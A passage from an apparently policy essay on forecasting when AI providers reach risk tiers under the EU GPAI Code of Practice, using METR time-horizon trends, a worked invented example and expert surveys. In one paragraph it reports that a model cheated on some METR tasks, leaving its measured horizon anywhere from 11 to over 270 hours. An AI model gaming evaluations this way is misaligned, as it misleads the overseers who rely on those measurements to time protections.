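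Other risks are harder to put on such a scale. For its biological tier, the template uses test scores instead of hours. A model is presumed to have reached the tier if it matches the biology test scores of three named models whose developers had already added protections as a precaution. The template leaves the tier for harmful manipulation blank, so a provider would have to invent a measure before it could make a forecast.

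### A worked example

The following provider and its numbers are invented. It sets its next cyber tier at tasks that take an expert 160 hours, or four working weeks, and its best model manages 40 hours. The horizon has to double twice, from 40 to 80 and from 80 to 160. In general:

months to the tier = doubling time in months × log₂(tier ÷ current horizon)

With a doubling time of 3, 5 or 8 months, the provider reaches the tier in 6, 10 or 16 months, respectively. Estimates based on real trends are similar. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its trend with more tasks and found that the doubling time depends heavily on the starting year.

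| Rate | Doubling time | Time for two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 5.8 months |
| Invented fast case | 3 months | 6 months |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 8.6 months |
| Invented middle case | 5 months | 10 months |
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 12.9 months |
| Invented slow case | 8 months | 16 months |

The middle case is within METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. The slow case is slower than any of METR's trends, so the provider would need a reason to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips for its next training run.

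The provider can enter the three results, 6, 10 and 16 months, as percentiles in METR's form only if it believes there is a 10% chance that its horizon will double every three months or faster and a 10% chance that doubling will take eight months or longer. It also has to adapt the trend to its own models, because METR tracks the best public models from the whole industry. If its strongest model is internal, the forecast should start from that model.

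### Placing the current model

The weakest assumption in this calculation is probably that the provider knows its model's horizon is 40 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the completion times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

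In the example, the true horizon could then be from about 17 to 92 hours. At a doubling time of five months, the tier would be 4 to 16 months away. That range is wider than the one the provider got by varying the doubling time from three to eight months. If the provider allows for both errors at once, the range becomes about 2 to 26 months.

Cheating by the model can make the estimate even more uncertain. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A provider with a 160-hour tier and a five-month doubling time would expect to reach the tier in 19 months based on the first figure and in 6 months based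 on the second, and would already have passed it based on the third.

Even the lowest figure is above the eight hours in METR's sample tiers. A provider that copied those tiers today might well have reached them already, and would then have to add a higher one.

METR's set also has too few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that its measurements above that length are unreliable. The invented provider would therefore need new tasks to measure either its model or its tier. If it built ten 160-hour tasks and had three experts attempt each, it would pay for 4,800 hours of work. It could instead ask experts to estimate the times, as METR did for 26 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but the result would be less certain.

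### When the benchmark is a poor guide to harm

An accurate forecast of benchmark scores can still be useless for planning protections. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a real attacker has to deal with unfamiliar networks and with defenders who respond. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and it warns in its template that benchmark scores don't map clearly to real-world harm.

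If the invented provider's model can manage only 10-hour tasks under realistic conditions, it is four doublings from the tier, and the middle estimate rises from 10 months to 20. The 10-month estimate can also be too long. A skilled criminal might do serious damage with a 40-hour model by handling the difficult steps personally. The harm would then already be possible, and protections timed for the 160-hour tier would arrive ten months late.

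Fitting the trend line more carefully does not correct this, because the mistake is in the definition of the tier. The provider can test the link between test results and actual risk by running its models in more realistic settings, or by asking specialists what a given result would mean. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines such judgements with historical cases to estimate risk from capability test results.

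For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters invited for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The participants estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, first as things stood and then in thirteen scenarios about what AI models could do. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

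A fivefold increase is a good reason to set a tier at that capability, but the figures are opinions about a rare event, and nobody can check them against a track record.

### What the trend leaves out

A provider that extends a trend line assumes that the causes of past progress will continue at the same rate. It can adjust the line for its own training plans and early test results.

The most important of these adjustments is now for AI's own contribution to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company evidence. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarises the assessment's main finding, which is that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on an internal index in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

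The index is not a time horizon, so the figure does not carry over directly. But if the invented provider's doubling time fell from five months to two and a half, it would reach its tier in five months, which is earlier than in its fast case.

A provider could easily overcorrect here. METR's template suggests surveying employees about how much AI raises their productivity, and Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. If the invented provider divided its ten months by twelve, it would expect to reach the tier in 25 days. Cotra explains that overall progress speeds up much less than the researchers do, because they still need computing power to test their ideas and because better software is only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. Further improvements also become harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace.

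Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. A provider's best reasons for its forecast are likely to be sensitive for the same reason, so the AI Office will be better placed than the public to judge whether a date is sensible.

After these adjustments, the invented provider might move its dates to 4, 9 and 18 months. It would justify them with the trend since 2023 and its own test results. It would state its assumptions that the next training run starts on time and that AI's help with research grows no further. It would also list the main uncertainties, which are the small number of long tasks and the gap between tests and real attacks. If the provider reached the tier early, the AI Office could then see which assumption had failed.

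### How accurate are such forecasts?

The evidence is limited, and much of it suggests that forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses forecasts for 2026 that a METR researcher made when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, the researcher already considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. In May, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours because the newest models were becoming too capable for its tasks.

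This forecast came from a specialist whose own organisation measures the quantity being forecast. A company forecasting harmful manipulation has no agreed measure and no long trend to work from, so its forecast will probably be less accurate.

Providers could also be caught unprepared in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts treated a model that could match a top virology team as a hypothetical scenario. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions developed with 57 expert virologists, several models outscored most of the human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Matching a top team is harder than beating most individuals, but a provider that considered the scenario remote would have had little time to prepare.

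Measurement error can also look like a forecasting error. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. A provider using the old figure would have had to bring forward its forecast for two doublings by more than two months.

By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. This makes forecasts harder to score as well as to make, because nobody can tell whether a forecast date was right without knowing when the model reached the tier.

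One remedy is to commit in advance to how a test result will change the forecast. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to AI models helps novices with laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. The participants also stated how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. Before its next round of evaluations, a provider could similarly write down which score would move its estimated date, and by how much, so that an unwelcome result would be harder to explain away.

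### What signatories have made public

Providers do not have to publish their timelines, so a public framework without dates is not evidence of a breach. A few public documents do show how a company handles such predictions.

Anthropic came close to a public tier forecast in its filings for a share offering. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. In early November 2026 it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company said it had met it.

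It based this decision on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the decision also took account of future models, and the Code's forecasts are meant to make such early action possible. But "imminently" is less useful than a date, since a reader could not have told whether it meant a week or six months. It turned out to mean about a week.

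Anthropic is more precise about its own safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal from February 2026 to build an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards. The company set a target date of 1 January 2027 with "moderate confidence" and finished on 6 October. A company has more control over its own projects than over the pace of AI progress, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would forecast reaching a tier.

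### Asking every provider the same questions

Signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code in the Signatory Taskforce. At its meeting on 27 March 2026, the Taskforce considered a joint approach to forecasting. Signatories would answer the same questions twice a year, and the answers would be combined without company names. There were doubts about the frequency and about what the exercise would mean for compliance.

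Each provider defines its own tiers, which makes forecasts hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, sees the same obstacle across the AI Office's enforcement, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds it in tests for biological risk, where methods, baselines and reporting formats all differ. Asking every provider the same questions would let the AI Office compare forecasts without imposing a single set of tiers. If one company's second cyber tier begins at 40-hour tasks and another's at 160, both can still say when they expect to have a model that completes 160-hour hacking tasks half the time.

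The median of providers' forecasts shows what a typical provider expects, but the danger may begin when the first company reaches a capability. If three providers each see a 20% chance of reaching it within a year, the median is 20%. The chance that at least one reaches it is 49% if their progress is independent (1 − 0.8³), but still 20% if they all depend on the same advances and would succeed or fail together. The true figure is probably between these two, so a useful summary would include the earliest dates and the spread of the forecasts.

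Surveying providers twice a year does not seem too often. With a doubling time of five months, time horizons more than double between rounds and grow about fivefold in a year. The invented provider's early date could pass before the next annual survey. The work would be modest if the questions stayed the same, though it would be a greater burden for a small provider with nobody assigned to forecasting.

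The doubts about compliance are harder to settle. If the AI Office could use the answers against a company, the company's lawyers would want to approve every number, and the numbers would become vaguer. But busy staff might answer carelessly if the answers had no consequences. A reasonable compromise would be to treat the survey as voluntary evidence that a provider may cite in its Framework.

Later work on the Code has dealt with other measures. The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered monitoring after release, copyright, and clauses that let a provider go further because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. CADE's report on the meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, does not mention forecasts. In October the Commission published DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of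 Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of who inside a company should answer for systemic risk, with a detailed checklist for providers. Similar guidance on forecasts could specify how much justification is enough, and whether a provider may rely on a public trend such as METR's or must test its own models against it.
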